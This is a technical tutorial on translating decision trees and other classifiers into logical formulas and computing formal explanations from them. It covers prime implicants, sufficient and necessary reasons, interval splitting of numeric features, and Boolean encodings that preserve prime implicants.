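# Compiling decision trees and other classifiers into logical expressions to explain their decisions

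## Classifiers as logical functions, and what a formal explanation is

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed, finite set of classes. A lender might use one to approve or refuse loans, and a hospital might use one to flag patients at risk. The input consists of features, which are variables such as age, income or the result of a blood test. An input with a value for every feature is an instance, and the class assigned to it is the decision on that instance. Most classifiers are now trained on past cases. The result may be a set of probabilities or a very large collection of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading these why a particular applicant was refused.

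One way to answer that question is to translate the classifier into a logical formula that makes the same decision on every input, and then compute explanations from the formula. Whatever follows from the formula then also holds for the classifier.

The decision tree is the easiest classifier to translate. Classification starts at the top node, called the root. Each node tests one feature, and the result determines which branch to follow, until the path ends at a leaf that carries a class. Suppose a lender records three yes/no features: whether the applicant has collateral (A), whether the applicant has a steady income (B), and whether the loan is large (C). The lender's tree tests C first. If the loan is large, the tree tests A and approves the applicants with collateral. If the loan is small, it tests B and approves the applicants with a steady income.

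### Why a classifier is a logical function

Three yes/no features allow only eight instances, so a table of eight rows describes the tree's behaviour completely.

| A (collateral) | B (income) | C (large loan) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | approve |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
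| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Any classifier that produces the same last column in the table, such as a neural network, is the same function as the tree. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use the example of a naive Bayes classifier, a probabilistic model that treats the features as independent of one another once the class is known. The classifier takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers yes if the probability passes a threshold, such as 90%. Although it computes with probabilities, its decisions can also be written as a table of eight rows, one for each combination of test results.

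We can mechanically turn a table into a formula for each class by joining the feature values in each of that class's rows with AND, then joining the rows with OR. The formula is true of exactly the instances in that class. In the 2023 tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche calls it the class formula and treats any classifier as a set of class formulas, one per class, such that every instance satisfies exactly one.

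The argument needs the number of distinguishable inputs to be finite. Numeric features such as age or income can take infinitely many values, but a decision tree only compares them with a few thresholds, so changing an age to another between the same thresholds never changes the decision. Size is a more serious difficulty, since thirty yes/no features already give a table with more than a billion rows. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, note that the table always exists in principle but may be infeasible to list. Practical methods therefore have to build the formula from the classifier's structure without writing out the table.

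### Literals, terms and prime implicants

A literal is a condition on one feature. A yes/no feature has two literals, A and its negation ¬A, and features with more values also permit literals that allow a set of values. A term joins literals on different features with AND, usually written by placing them side by side, so AB¬C means "A and B and not C". An instance is a term that has a literal for every feature. A clause joins literals with OR, written ∨.

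A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, and one in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses. The two approving paths of the lender's tree give the DNF AC ∨ B¬C. The same function has a CNF, which Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, use as their worked example:

f = (A ∨ ¬C)(B ∨ C)(A ∨ B)

An implicant of f is a term that guarantees that f is true. ABC is an implicant because the lender approves every applicant who has collateral and an income and wants a large loan. B can be removed, since AC also guarantees approval. Neither A nor C can then be removed. C alone includes applicants without collateral, whom the lender refuses, and A alone includes refused applicants who have collateral but no income and want a small loan. An implicant is prime if removing any part of it leaves a term that no longer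 guarantees that f is true. The function f has exactly three prime implicants, AB, AC and B¬C.

AB alone is not a path in the tree. The tree tests the size of the loan first, so C appears on every path, even though an applicant with both collateral and an income is approved whatever the size. The path that an instance took through a tree can therefore be a poor explanation of the decision. Prime implicants depend only on the function, so any other classifier with the same table has the same three.

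### Sufficient and necessary reasons

The prime implicants of f that are true of an instance explain a positive decision on it. For example, an applicant with collateral and an income who wants a small loan is the instance AB¬C. Two prime implicants are true of this instance, AB and B¬C. Each is a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal subset of the instance's feature values that guarantees the decision.

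Explaining a refusal requires the complement ¬f, because the prime implicants of f describe only approvals. The complement is true wherever f is false, and its prime implicants are ¬AC, ¬B¬C and ¬A¬B. An applicant with an income but no collateral who asks for a large loan is the instance ¬ABC. Only the prime implicant ¬AC is true of this applicant, so the income is irrelevant and the one sufficient reason for the refusal is a large loan without collateral.

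Here, a reason is minimal if nothing can be left out of it, even when a shorter reason exists. In a small university-admissions classifier that Shih and colleagues work through, a candidate who meets all four criteria has three sufficient reasons, one with two features and two with three.

A necessary reason is a minimal set of the instance's feature values that can be changed to flip the decision. AB¬C has two. The applicant would be refused after losing the income, or after both losing the collateral and asking for a large loan, since neither of those last two changes is enough alone. The necessary reasons are the minimal sets of features that overlap with every sufficient reason, and vice versa, so each kind of reason determines the other. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work on fault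 diagnosis in the 1980s.

The names vary between research groups. Shih and colleagues introduced sufficient reasons as PI-explanations (short for prime implicant explanations), and other authors call them abductive explanations. Darwiche and Hirth (2022), in *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*, prefer "sufficient reason" and also define a single formula, the complete reason, that contains all the sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons are also called contrastive explanations, and sometimes counterfactual explanations.

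"Counterfactual" now also has a narrower use. A necessary reason establishes only that some change flips the decision while every other feature stays the same. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues defined a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which also lists the values that must stay the same and guarantees a different decision however the remaining features vary. For the applicant above, one such explanation is losing the income while the loan stays small, which leads to refusal with or without collateral.

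### From circuit design to explanation

The logician Willard Quine used prime implicants in 1952 to simplify logical formulas, and the engineer Edward McCluskey extended the method in 1956, when a shorter formula meant a cheaper switching circuit. Their procedure merges rows of the table that differ in a single feature, so that ABC and AB¬C become AB, and repeats this until no merge is possible. The terms that remain are the prime implicants. A second step picks the smallest set of them that still expresses the whole function.

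Circuit design and explanation differ at that second step. For the lender's function, AC ∨ B¬C is already complete, so a circuit designer drops AB as redundant. Someone explaining decisions needs AB because it is a valid reason for an applicant with collateral and an income, and the only one that does not depend on the size of the loan. Darwiche and Hirth therefore warn that using only some of the prime implicants may leave explanations incomplete.

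Researchers in artificial intelligence have also used prime implicants, for example in fault diagnosis. In 1992 Johan de Kleer and colleagues used them to describe which components of a malfunctioning device could be healthy or faulty. In 2003 Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche showed how to convert a naive Bayes classifier into an equivalent graph of tests. Shih and colleagues extended the conversion to a wider class of probabilistic models in 2018 and extracted prime implicants from the result as explanations. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, published the same year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed the same kind of explanation for neural networks without the conversion. In 2019 they applied their method to boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees.

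### Compiling once or solving each time

The conversion is an instance of knowledge compilation. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis 2011, first published in 2002) describes this as translating a formula once, off-line, into a form that allows later questions to be answered efficiently. The translation may take a lot of computation, but a lender who has to explain thousands of decisions by the same model only has to do it once.

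The difficulty is the size of the compiled form. Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen forms by compactness and by which questions and operations they make easy. In the main sequence of forms they rank, each added restriction makes the form less compact. Ignatiev and colleagues gave the exponential worst-case size as a reason not to compile at all.

Their alternative computes one explanation on demand. It starts from the full instance and tries to delete each literal in turn. After each deletion, a solver (a general program for logical or numerical constraints) checks whether the remaining literals still force the decision. If they do, the literal stays deleted. For the instance AB¬C, the procedure deletes A, cannot delete B or ¬C, and returns B¬C. If it had started with ¬C, it would have returned AB.

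Comparing such methods requires four classes of yes/no question from complexity theory.

- **P** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in time polynomial in the size of the input.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, for example whether any input makes a formula true.
- **coNP** contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof, for example whether a term is an implicant, where one counterexample settles the matter.
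- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy** contains questions that nest one search inside another, for example whether some set of five feature values forces the decision for every way of filling in the rest.

A problem is hard for a class if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class. For an arbitrary formula, finding one sufficient reason takes a number of calls to an NP solver that grows linearly with the number of features, whereas finding the shortest is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. These are worst-case results. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and that leading solvers for mixed-integer linear programming, a widely used kind of problem, have become between a thousand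 and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

### What heuristic explainers leave open

The best-known explanation tools do not need a formula or compiled form of the classifier. LIME generates inputs close to the instance, queries the classifier on them and fits a simpler model to the outputs. Anchors looks for a subset of the instance's values that very probably leads to the same decision when the other values vary according to some distribution. As Shih and colleagues observe, a sufficient reason is the limiting case in which that probability is exactly one. Both tools work on any classifier that accepts queries, but neither can rule out a counterexample it did not sample.

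*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example with a very small boosted-tree model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, Anchors explained the decision "reptile" by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The formal explanation is longer: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. It omits venom, the only feature that raises the model's score for reptiles, because with these six values fixed, every other class scores so low that the model predicts "reptile" whether or not the animal is venomous.

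The same researchers then trained boosted trees on five datasets and used a solver to search the whole input space for counterexamples to each explanation. The table gives the share of explanations that had a counterexample, and the average number of features in Anchors' explanations and in the minimal correct ones.

| Dataset (what the model predicts) | LIME, with counterexample | Anchors, with counterexample | Features, Anchors | Features, minimal correct |
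|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (high income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (bad loan) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (reoffending) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (credit risk) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures hold the tools to a stricter standard than they were designed to meet. An Anchors explanation is only meant to hold with high probability, so a single counterexample does not refute it. Many points in the input space also combine values that no real person has. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) uses background knowledge extracted from data to exclude some of those combinations. The heuristic explanations are then correct more often, mostly above 60% for Anchors and above 40% for LIME. The toad was a real row of the data, so it was not one of these unrealistic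 combinations.

SHAP, another popular tool, gives each feature a numerical score using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Létoffé and colleagues constructed a small decision tree with three features. For one instance, the first feature alone determines the decision and the other two are irrelevant, yet SHAP scores the first feature 0 and the others about 0.08 and −0.5. A constructed example proves that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

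On the german dataset, a minimal explanation that is guaranteed to be correct averages nine features, while Anchors offers about two, and a reader may find nine conditions hard to take in. The guarantee also takes more computing time. On the same dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues needed about 8 seconds on average to correct a faulty explanation and about 63 to find a shortest one, although both averages stayed below two seconds on each of the other four datasets.

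## Writing a decision tree as a multi-valued expression

The lender's tree had only yes/no features, so A, B, C and their negations were enough to write its class formula. Trees trained on real data usually also test numbers, such as age, and categories with several values, such as blood type. A multi-valued expression can describe these trees too. It uses AND, OR and NOT to combine statements that a feature has a particular value, such as "blood type = AB". Categories already have a finite list of values, and the tree's thresholds divide a number's range into a finite list of intervals that can serve as its values.

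### Cutting numeric features into intervals

Choi and colleagues give a small example with two numeric features, X and Y, and two classes, YES and NO.

- The root tests whether X is below 2.
- If X is below 2, the next node tests whether Y is below −7. The decision is NO if it is and YES if it is not.
- If X is 2 or more, the next node tests whether X is below 6. The decision is YES if it is and NO if it is not.

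The tree compares X with two thresholds, 2 and 6, which cut the number line into three intervals: x1 (below 2), x2 (at least 2 but below 6) and x3 (6 or more). It compares Y with one threshold, −7, which gives two intervals, y1 (below −7) and y2 (−7 or more). Every input falls into one of 3 × 2 = 6 cells.

| | y1 (Y below −7) | y2 (Y at least −7) |
|---|---|---|
| **x1** (X below 2) | NO | YES |
| **x2** (X from 2 up to 6) | YES | YES |
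| **x3** (X at least 6) | NO | NO |

If the nodes that test a feature use n different thresholds across the whole tree, those thresholds divide the feature's values into n + 1 intervals.

Replacing numbers with intervals does not change any decision, because no test in the tree separates two inputs whose values fall in the same intervals. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) illustrates this with a tree that identifies species of iris from the width and length of their petals. The tree has three thresholds for width (0.6, 1.5 and 1.7) and one for length (4.9), so width has four intervals and length has two. The original tree and the version with intervals assign the same species to a flower with petals 0.8 wide and 5.3 long.

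The intervals don't preserve the distances between inputs. For example, X = 5.9 is much closer to a change of decision than X = 3, but both become x2. The intervals are also specific to one tree, and retraining it on new data will usually move the thresholds.

The number of intervals per feature can stay moderate even in a large tree. Darwiche and Ji trained trees on ten public datasets. The largest tree, which classifies small images of clothing, has 6,681 nodes and tests 734 numeric features, none with more than 29 intervals. But each feature has at least two intervals, so there are more than 10²²⁰ cells, too many to list in a grid like the one above. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, have even more thresholds, and Darwiche mentions forests in which a single feature has thousands of values.

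### Joining the paths

The most direct way to write a class formula is to take the OR of the paths that end in that class. This method gave AC ∨ B¬C for the lender's tree.

Two paths in the example end in YES. On one of them X is below 2 and Y is at least −7, which gives X=x1 ∧ Y=y2, where ∧ means AND. On the other, X is at least 2 and also below 6. These two conditions on the same feature combine into one: the sets {x2, x3} and {x1, x2} have only x2 in common, so the path gives X=x2. The class formula for YES is

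(X=x1 ∧ Y=y2) ∨ X=x2

The paths that end in NO give (X=x1 ∧ Y=y1) ∨ X=x3 in the same way.

The method also works for more than two classes. Darwiche gives an example with three classes and three features, X, Y and Z, each with three values. The symbol ∈ means "is one of".

| Class | Formula | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | X∈{x1,x2} ∨ (X=x3 ∧ Y=y1 ∧ Z∈{z1,z3}) | 20 |
| c2 | X=x3 ∧ Z=z2 | 3 |
| c3 | X=x3 ∧ Y∈{y2,y3} ∧ Z∈{z1,z3} | 4 |

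Each of the 27 instances satisfies exactly one formula. Joining two of the formulas with OR merges their classes. For example, if a lender has separate classes for large loans, small loans and refusals, merging the last two helps explain why an applicant did not get a large loan. When several trees vote, the vote can end in a tie. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026), an instance then satisfies the formula of every class tied for the most votes.

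A tree's path formula is never much larger than the tree. Each leaf contributes one term, and a term has at most one condition per feature. The clothing tree has 3,341 leaves, so the formulas for its ten classes contain 3,341 terms in total.

Decision graphs, in which branches can merge, have no such limit, because a few nodes can lie on many paths. For example, a graph that decides whether an odd number of 20 yes/no features are true needs only 39 test nodes. It has one for the first feature and two for each of the others, one for when the count so far is odd and one for when it is even. But the path formula has 524,288 terms, one for each path that leads to YES.

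### The recursive closed form

Darwiche and Ji give a construction that does not list the paths. It assigns a formula to every node, starting from the leaves, and the root's formula is the class formula. For a class c, the rules are:

- The formula of a leaf is *true* if the leaf carries class c, and *false* if it carries any other class.
- The formula of a node that tests feature X has one part for each outgoing edge, and AND joins the parts. If the edge is for the values in a set S, its part is (formula of the child) ∨ X∉S, where ∉ means "is not one of".

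Each part means that if the value of X leads along this edge, the child must assign class c. An instance that reaches the node takes only one edge, so the parts for the other edges are automatically true.

The formula for YES in the example takes three steps.

1. The node that tests Y leads to NO for y1 and to YES for y2. Its formula is (*false* ∨ Y∉{y1}) ∧ (*true* ∨ Y∉{y2}), which simplifies to Y=y2.
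2. The lower node that tests X leads to YES for x2 and to NO for x3. Its formula is (*true* ∨ X∉{x2}) ∧ (*false* ∨ X∉{x3}), which simplifies to X∈{x1,x2}.
3. The root leads to the Y node for x1 and to the lower X node for x2 and x3. Its formula is (Y=y2 ∨ X∉{x1}) ∧ (X∈{x1,x2} ∨ X∉{x2,x3}). In the right-hand part, X∉{x2,x3} only allows x1, which X∈{x1,x2} already allows, so it can go.

The result is

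(Y=y2 ∨ X∈{x2,x3}) ∧ X∈{x1,x2}

This agrees with the path formula. The condition X∈{x1,x2} rules out x3. If X is x2, the bracket is true for any value of Y, and if X is x1, the bracket requires Y=y2. So the formula is true in exactly the three YES cells of the grid.

Darwiche and Ji prove that the construction is correct for every tree by negating the formula for all the other classes. By De Morgan's law, negation swaps AND with OR and replaces each condition with its opposite. In the example, the formula for NO is (X=x1 ∧ Y=y1) ∨ X=x3. Its negation is (X∈{x2,x3} ∨ Y=y2) ∧ X∈{x1,x2}, which is the formula above written in a different order.

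*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) uses the same idea for trees with two classes. It negates every path that leads to the opposite class, which turns each path into a clause, and joins the clauses with AND. The size of the resulting CNF is at most proportional to the number of features times the number of nodes. The method keeps conditions such as "X is at most 6" as literals, so it does not need to split the features into intervals first.

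Building the recursive form takes linear time for graphs as well as trees, as long as the formula for a node with several incoming branches is stored once and reused. The graph for 20 yes/no features has 78 edges from its test nodes, so its formula has 78 parts instead of half a million terms. A recursive formula that joins the edges with OR, using parts of the form "X∈S and the child's formula", would be just as small. Darwiche and Ji chose the version with AND because the reasons for a decision can be computed from it in linear time.

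### Testing the same feature twice

That linear-time computation depends on how often a path tests the same feature. With yes/no features, a path is usually required to test each feature at most once, and a second test would add no information anyway. Trees with numeric features often break this rule, as in the example, which tests X twice on the way to x2.

Darwiche and Ji relax the rule to the weak test-once property. The first test of a feature on a path must divide all the feature's values among its edges, without overlap. Each later test of that feature must divide exactly the values that remain after the previous one. In the example, the root divides {x1, x2, x3} into {x1} and {x2, x3}, and the lower node divides {x2, x3} into {x2} and {x3}. One path in the iris tree tests petal width three times. The first test splits off widths up to 0.6, the next splits off widths above 1.7, and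 the last separates the two intervals that remain.

Any tree with thresholds can be made to meet this condition by labeling each edge with only the intervals that can still reach it and removing any test that sends all the remaining intervals the same way. Edges further down a path then allow fewer values of X, so the conditions "X∉S" that they add to the formula are weaker. This nesting allows Darwiche and Ji to process a formula in which the same feature occurs several times.

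The condition does restrict decision graphs. Suppose two branches merge at a node that tests X, one with {x1, x2} still possible and the other with {x2, x3}. The node's edges cannot divide both sets exactly, so the graph needs a separate copy of the node for each branch.

### Weakening a term by widening a literal

The formulas above use conditions that allow several values, such as X∈{x1,x2}. Choi and colleagues define a literal for a multi-valued feature as a condition that allows at least one of the feature's values but not all of them. A feature with three values therefore has six literals, one for each value and one for each pair. A literal is simple if it names a single value and general if it allows a set. The values in a set need not be neighbours. For example, X∈{x1,x3} means X is below 2 or at least 6.

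Terms and implicants keep their earlier meaning, and an implicant is prime if no weaker term is also an implicant. With yes/no features, the only way to weaken a term is to drop a literal. When features have more than two values, adding values to a literal's set also weakens the term. Dropping a literal is equivalent to expanding its set to include every value.

This makes a difference for the term X=x1 ∧ Y=y2, which came from a path in the example. Neither literal can be dropped:

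- Without the literal for X, the term becomes Y=y2, which includes the cell x3, y2, where the decision is NO.
- Without the literal for Y, it becomes X=x1, which includes the cell x1, y1, where the decision is also NO.

Even so, the term is not prime, because X=x1 can be widened:

X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2

This covers two cells, and the decision in both is YES. It cannot be weakened, since adding x3 would leave only Y=y2, which is not an implicant, and dropping Y would let in the cell x1, y1, where the decision is not YES. It is therefore a prime implicant, and the only other one is X=x2. With yes/no features, two implicants that use the same features and are both true of some instance are either both prime or both not prime.

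The two prime implicants mean that the decision is YES whenever X is below 6 and Y is at least −7, and also whenever X is between 2 and 6. The input X = 3, Y = 12 satisfies both, so both are candidates for explaining its decision, although not every prime implicant of this kind is a good explanation. The prime implicants for NO are X=x3 and X∈{x1,x3} ∧ Y=y1. The second allows X to be below 2 or at least 6, but not in between.

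Widening can also make conditions easier to read. Darwiche's tutorial gives a tree that classifies people by age and body-mass index (BMI), with three paths that lead to YES. Widening the literals turns the terms for these paths into the formula's three prime implicants.

| Term from the path | Prime implicant |
|---|---|
| age below 18, BMI at least 30 | BMI at least 30 |
| age from 18 up to 40, BMI at least 27 | age at least 18, BMI at least 27 |
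| age at least 40, BMI at least 25 | age at least 40, BMI at least 25 |

The upper age limits in the first two rows were there only because the tree tests age before BMI.

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, give a rule called consensus for finding prime implicants from a path formula. The rule applies to two terms that both have a literal on some feature, where neither literal's set of values contains the other's. It produces a new term that assigns the union of the two sets to that feature and joins this with all the remaining literals by AND, unless the remaining literals contradict each other. For example, X=x1 ∧ Y=y2 and X=x2 produce X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2. Repeating this until no new terms appear, and deleting every term that implies another, leaves exactly the prime implicants.

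The recursive form of the example leads to the same two terms by multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra:

(Y=y2 ∧ X∈{x1,x2}) ∨ (X∈{x2,x3} ∧ X∈{x1,x2})

The right-hand bracket reduces to X=x2. This works for any conjunction of clauses, as long as the last step deletes redundant terms, because Ji and Darwiche prove that the prime implicants of a conjunction always come from combining those of its parts.

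Some authors define prime implicants without widening. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) also applies prime implicants beyond yes/no features but, like Darwiche and Ji in 2022, requires only that no literal can be dropped. By that definition, the path term X=x1 ∧ Y=y2 is already prime, and so is "age from 18 up to 40, BMI at least 27". The two definitions are the same when every feature is yes/no.

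## Encoding the expression in Boolean variables without losing its prime implicants

Most software that reasons about formulas accepts only Boolean variables. Examples are satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist, and compilers that turn formulas into tractable forms. Researchers have spent decades on algorithms for the prime implicants of Boolean formulas, but Ji and Darwiche found very little work on formulas with multi-valued features. To use these tools on a tree with numeric or categorical features, one has to replace each such feature with Boolean variables.

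An encoding gives each value of a feature a code, which is a pattern of trues and falses. Choi and colleagues studied three encodings. The table shows each encoding's codes for a feature X with four values, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

| Value of X | Prefix (p2 p3 p4) | Highest-bit (h2 h3 h4) | One-hot (x1 x2 x3 x4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 000 | 000 | 1000 |
| x2 | 100 | 100 | 0100 |
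| x3 | 110 | 010, 110 | 0010 |
| x4 | 111 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 0001 |

### What prime implicants require of a code

A SAT solver only has to determine whether some instance satisfies a formula, and a model counter how many do. Both give the right answer if every value has one code and a constraint rules out the bit patterns that are not codes, regardless of which pattern is assigned to which value.

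The choice of encoding matters for prime implicants because some encodings have no Boolean term that represents a condition such as X∈{x1,x3}. A term fixes some variables and leaves the others free, so it covers every pattern that agrees with it on the fixed variables. To represent X∈{x1,x3}, a term has to cover the codes of x1 and x3 and no code of any other value.

Choi and colleagues therefore require that every literal, including the general ones, have a Boolean term, and that a weaker literal have a weaker term. Each Boolean prime implicant can then be translated back without comparing it with the others. Their test case is the formula "X=x1 or X=x3" for a feature with four values. This formula is a single general literal, so its only prime implicant is itself, and a suitable encoding should return it whole.

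### The prefix encoding and threshold tests

The prefix encoding uses one variable fewer than there are values. The code for the i-th value starts with i − 1 trues, and the rest are false. For four values, the variables are p2, p3 and p4, and a constraint requires that p3 implies p2 and p4 implies p3. This excludes patterns such as 010, in which a true follows a false.

The test case fails because no term represents exactly "x1 or x3". The codes of x1 and x3 are 000 and 110, which differ in p2 and p3, so a term that covers both can contain only p4. That leaves ¬p4, which also covers 100, the code of x2. At best, an algorithm will return X=x1 and X=x3 as two separate reasons.

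Many tools use this encoding without naming it, because treating each threshold test in a tree as a Boolean variable produces it. In the tree with features X and Y, let p2 mean "X is at least 2" and p3 mean "X is at least 6". Both are false for X below 2, only p2 is true from 2 up to but not including 6, and both are true from 6 upwards. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, build their explanations from such tests and add constraints like "at least 40 implies at least 30", of the same form as "p3 implies p2". *Why this and not that?* (2025) likewise uses the tree's learned thresholds to turn instances into Boolean form.

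With threshold variables, an explanation can only restrict a number to a range without gaps. Both prime implicants for YES in the running example can still be expressed, since "X from 2 up to 6" and "X below 6" are such ranges. But one of the two for NO cannot, because X∈{x1,x3} ∧ Y=y1 means that X is below 2 or at least 6, and Y is below −7. For the input X = 0, Y = −20, the explanation becomes "X below 2 and Y below −7". This guarantees the decision, but the reader does not learn that an X of at least 6 would also have led to NO.

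A feature with four values has 14 literals, and prefix terms can express 9 of them. With 29 values, the most of any feature in the clothing tree, they can express 434 out of more than 500 million. For numbers this may be a small loss, since a range with several gaps is hard to read. For categories the restriction makes little sense, because their order is arbitrary. If the blood types are in the order A, B, AB, O, a term can express "A or B" but not "A or AB".

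Threshold conditions are still more general than the exact values in an instance. Audemard and colleagues use a tree that grants a loan to anyone who earns at least $40,000, or who earns at least $30,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. For an applicant who earns $45,000 and has repaid a loan, the only sufficient reason in terms of exact values is "income = $45,000". With threshold conditions, there are two sufficient reasons, which match the tree's two rules.

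### The highest-bit encoding

The highest-bit encoding needs no constraint, because every pattern encodes some value. If all the variables are false, the value is x1. Otherwise, the highest-numbered true variable determines the value, whatever the lower ones are. Some ranges have short terms, such as ¬h3¬h4 for "x1 or x2".

The test case becomes (¬h2¬h3¬h4) ∨ (h3¬h4), which has two prime implicants:

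- h3¬h4 means X=x3. This is an implicant of the original formula but not a prime one, since x1 could be added.
- ¬h2¬h4 covers the patterns 000 and 010. The first is the code of x1, but the second is only one of the two codes of x3. The term leaves out 110, so it does not correspond to any set of values.

The lower variables cause the problem because they have no effect on the value once a higher one is true, yet the algorithm still treats inputs that differ only in those variables as different. A model counter would also overcount unless it corrected for the duplicates, because it would find three patterns for the two values.

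### The one-hot encoding

The one-hot encoding has a variable for each value, and exactly one of them is true. It dates back to Johan de Kleer's work in 1989 and is commonly used with SAT solvers. Choi and colleagues found that it preserves prime implicants, provided that the usual method is changed in two ways.

**Each literal is encoded by negating the values it excludes.** The usual encoding of X=x2 is the variable x2. For a feature with three values, Choi and colleagues instead write X=x2 as ¬x1¬x3 and X∈{x1,x2} as ¬x3. Every literal then becomes a term containing only negated variables, which they call a negative term. Weakening a literal by adding a value to its set removes one negated variable from its term, and dropping a Boolean literal is the only kind of weakening that Boolean algorithms can perform. The encoding also handles the test case, since "x1 or x3" becomes ¬x2¬x4.

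The class formula for YES in the running example, (X=x1 ∧ Y=y2) ∨ X=x2, becomes

(¬x2¬x3¬y1) ∨ (¬x1¬x3)

Its multi-valued prime implicants, X=x2 and X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2, should be encoded as ¬x1¬x3 and ¬x3¬y1. But the prime implicants of the formula above are ¬x1¬x3 and ¬x2¬x3¬y1. The second is the old path term, X=x1 ∧ Y=y2, and the wider reason, ¬x3¬y1, is missing. The algorithm rejects it because the formula is false when x1 and x2 are both true. No input makes both true, but the formula doesn't exclude that case.

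To preserve the prime implicants, the exactly-one constraint should be the antecedent of an implication, with the formula as its consequent. The constraint is usually joined to the formula with AND, which works for satisfiability and counting but makes the problem with prime implicants worse. An implicant would then have to guarantee the constraint as well as the decision, and any variable it leaves open could break the constraint. In the example, the prime implicants would be the complete codes of the three YES cells, with all five variables fixed, so every explanation would repeat the whole instance.

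Choi and colleagues instead compute the prime implicants of "constraint implies formula". This implication is true for every impossible pattern, so these patterns can no longer prevent a term from being an implicant. In the running example, the implication has nine prime implicants.

| Prime implicant | Meaning | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x1¬x3 | X=x2 | yes |
| x2 | X=x2 | no, duplicate |
| ¬x3¬y1 | X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2 | yes |
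| ¬x3y2 | X∈{x1,x2} ∧ Y=y2 | no, duplicate |
| x1¬y1 and x1y2 | X=x1 ∧ Y=y2 | no, too narrow |
| x1x3 and y1y2 | two values at once | no, impossible |
| ¬y1¬y2 | no value for Y | no, impossible |

The right terms are those that contain only negated variables and leave each feature at least one possible value. Choi and colleagues note that the prime-implicant algorithm of Shih and colleagues can skip all other terms during its search. The second condition doesn't need checking when explaining a given instance, because no instance satisfies a term that rules out every value of a feature.

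### The correspondence theorem

Choi and colleagues prove that this procedure always works. They show that the prime implicants of a multi-valued expression correspond one-to-one to the prime implicants of "constraint implies encoded formula" that are negative and consistent with the constraint.

1. Each multi-valued term has exactly one negative Boolean term that is consistent with the constraint, and each such Boolean term comes from one multi-valued term. A weaker multi-valued term corresponds to a Boolean term with fewer literals.
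2. A multi-valued term is an implicant of the expression if and only if its Boolean term is an implicant of the implication. The instances that the multi-valued term covers match the valid patterns that the Boolean term covers, and the decisions on them are the same. The Boolean term also covers invalid patterns, but the implication is true of all of those.
3. Suppose that a multi-valued term is prime but its Boolean term is not. Then some of the Boolean literals can go, and the shorter term is still an implicant. It is also still negative and consistent with the constraint, so by step 1 it stands for a weaker multi-valued term, and by step 2 that term is an implicant. This contradicts the assumption that the original was prime. The same argument works in the other direction.

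The encoding gets large when features have many values. The usual exactly-one constraint has one clause that requires at least one value and, for each pair of values, a clause that forbids both. That makes 407 clauses for 29 values and almost half a million for 1,000. For forests whose features have that many values, Darwiche works directly with multi-valued formulas.

### Why explainers that only test consistency are safe

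Some explainers use the usual one-hot encoding and still get correct results. Choi and colleagues give the example of Xplainer, the solver-based system that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied to boosted trees in 2019. It uses the deletion procedure from the first section, in which a solver checks whether the remaining feature values still force the decision, so it never needs the prime implicants of the encoded formula.

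The solver checks this by looking for a counterexample, a pattern that has the remaining feature values, obeys the exactly-one constraints, and gets a different decision. If there is no counterexample, the remaining values force the decision. AND is the right way to attach the constraint here, because "these values imply that the constraint implies the decision" means the same as "no valid pattern with these values gets a different decision". It also doesn't matter whether X=x2 appears as x2 or as ¬x1¬x3, since these are equivalent in every valid pattern. The formula may also contain auxiliary variables, such as those that count the votes in a forest.

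The procedure deletes whole feature values and never widens them. For the input X = 0, Y = 12, it therefore returns the path term "X below 2 and Y at least −7" and misses the wider prime implicant, "X below 6 and Y at least −7".

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) uses a variable for each category and for each interval between neighbouring thresholds. A test in a tree is then true if and only if the variable for one of its intervals is true. These definitions get long when there are many intervals, so the encoding shortens them with auxiliary variables, which also speed up the solver's inferences.

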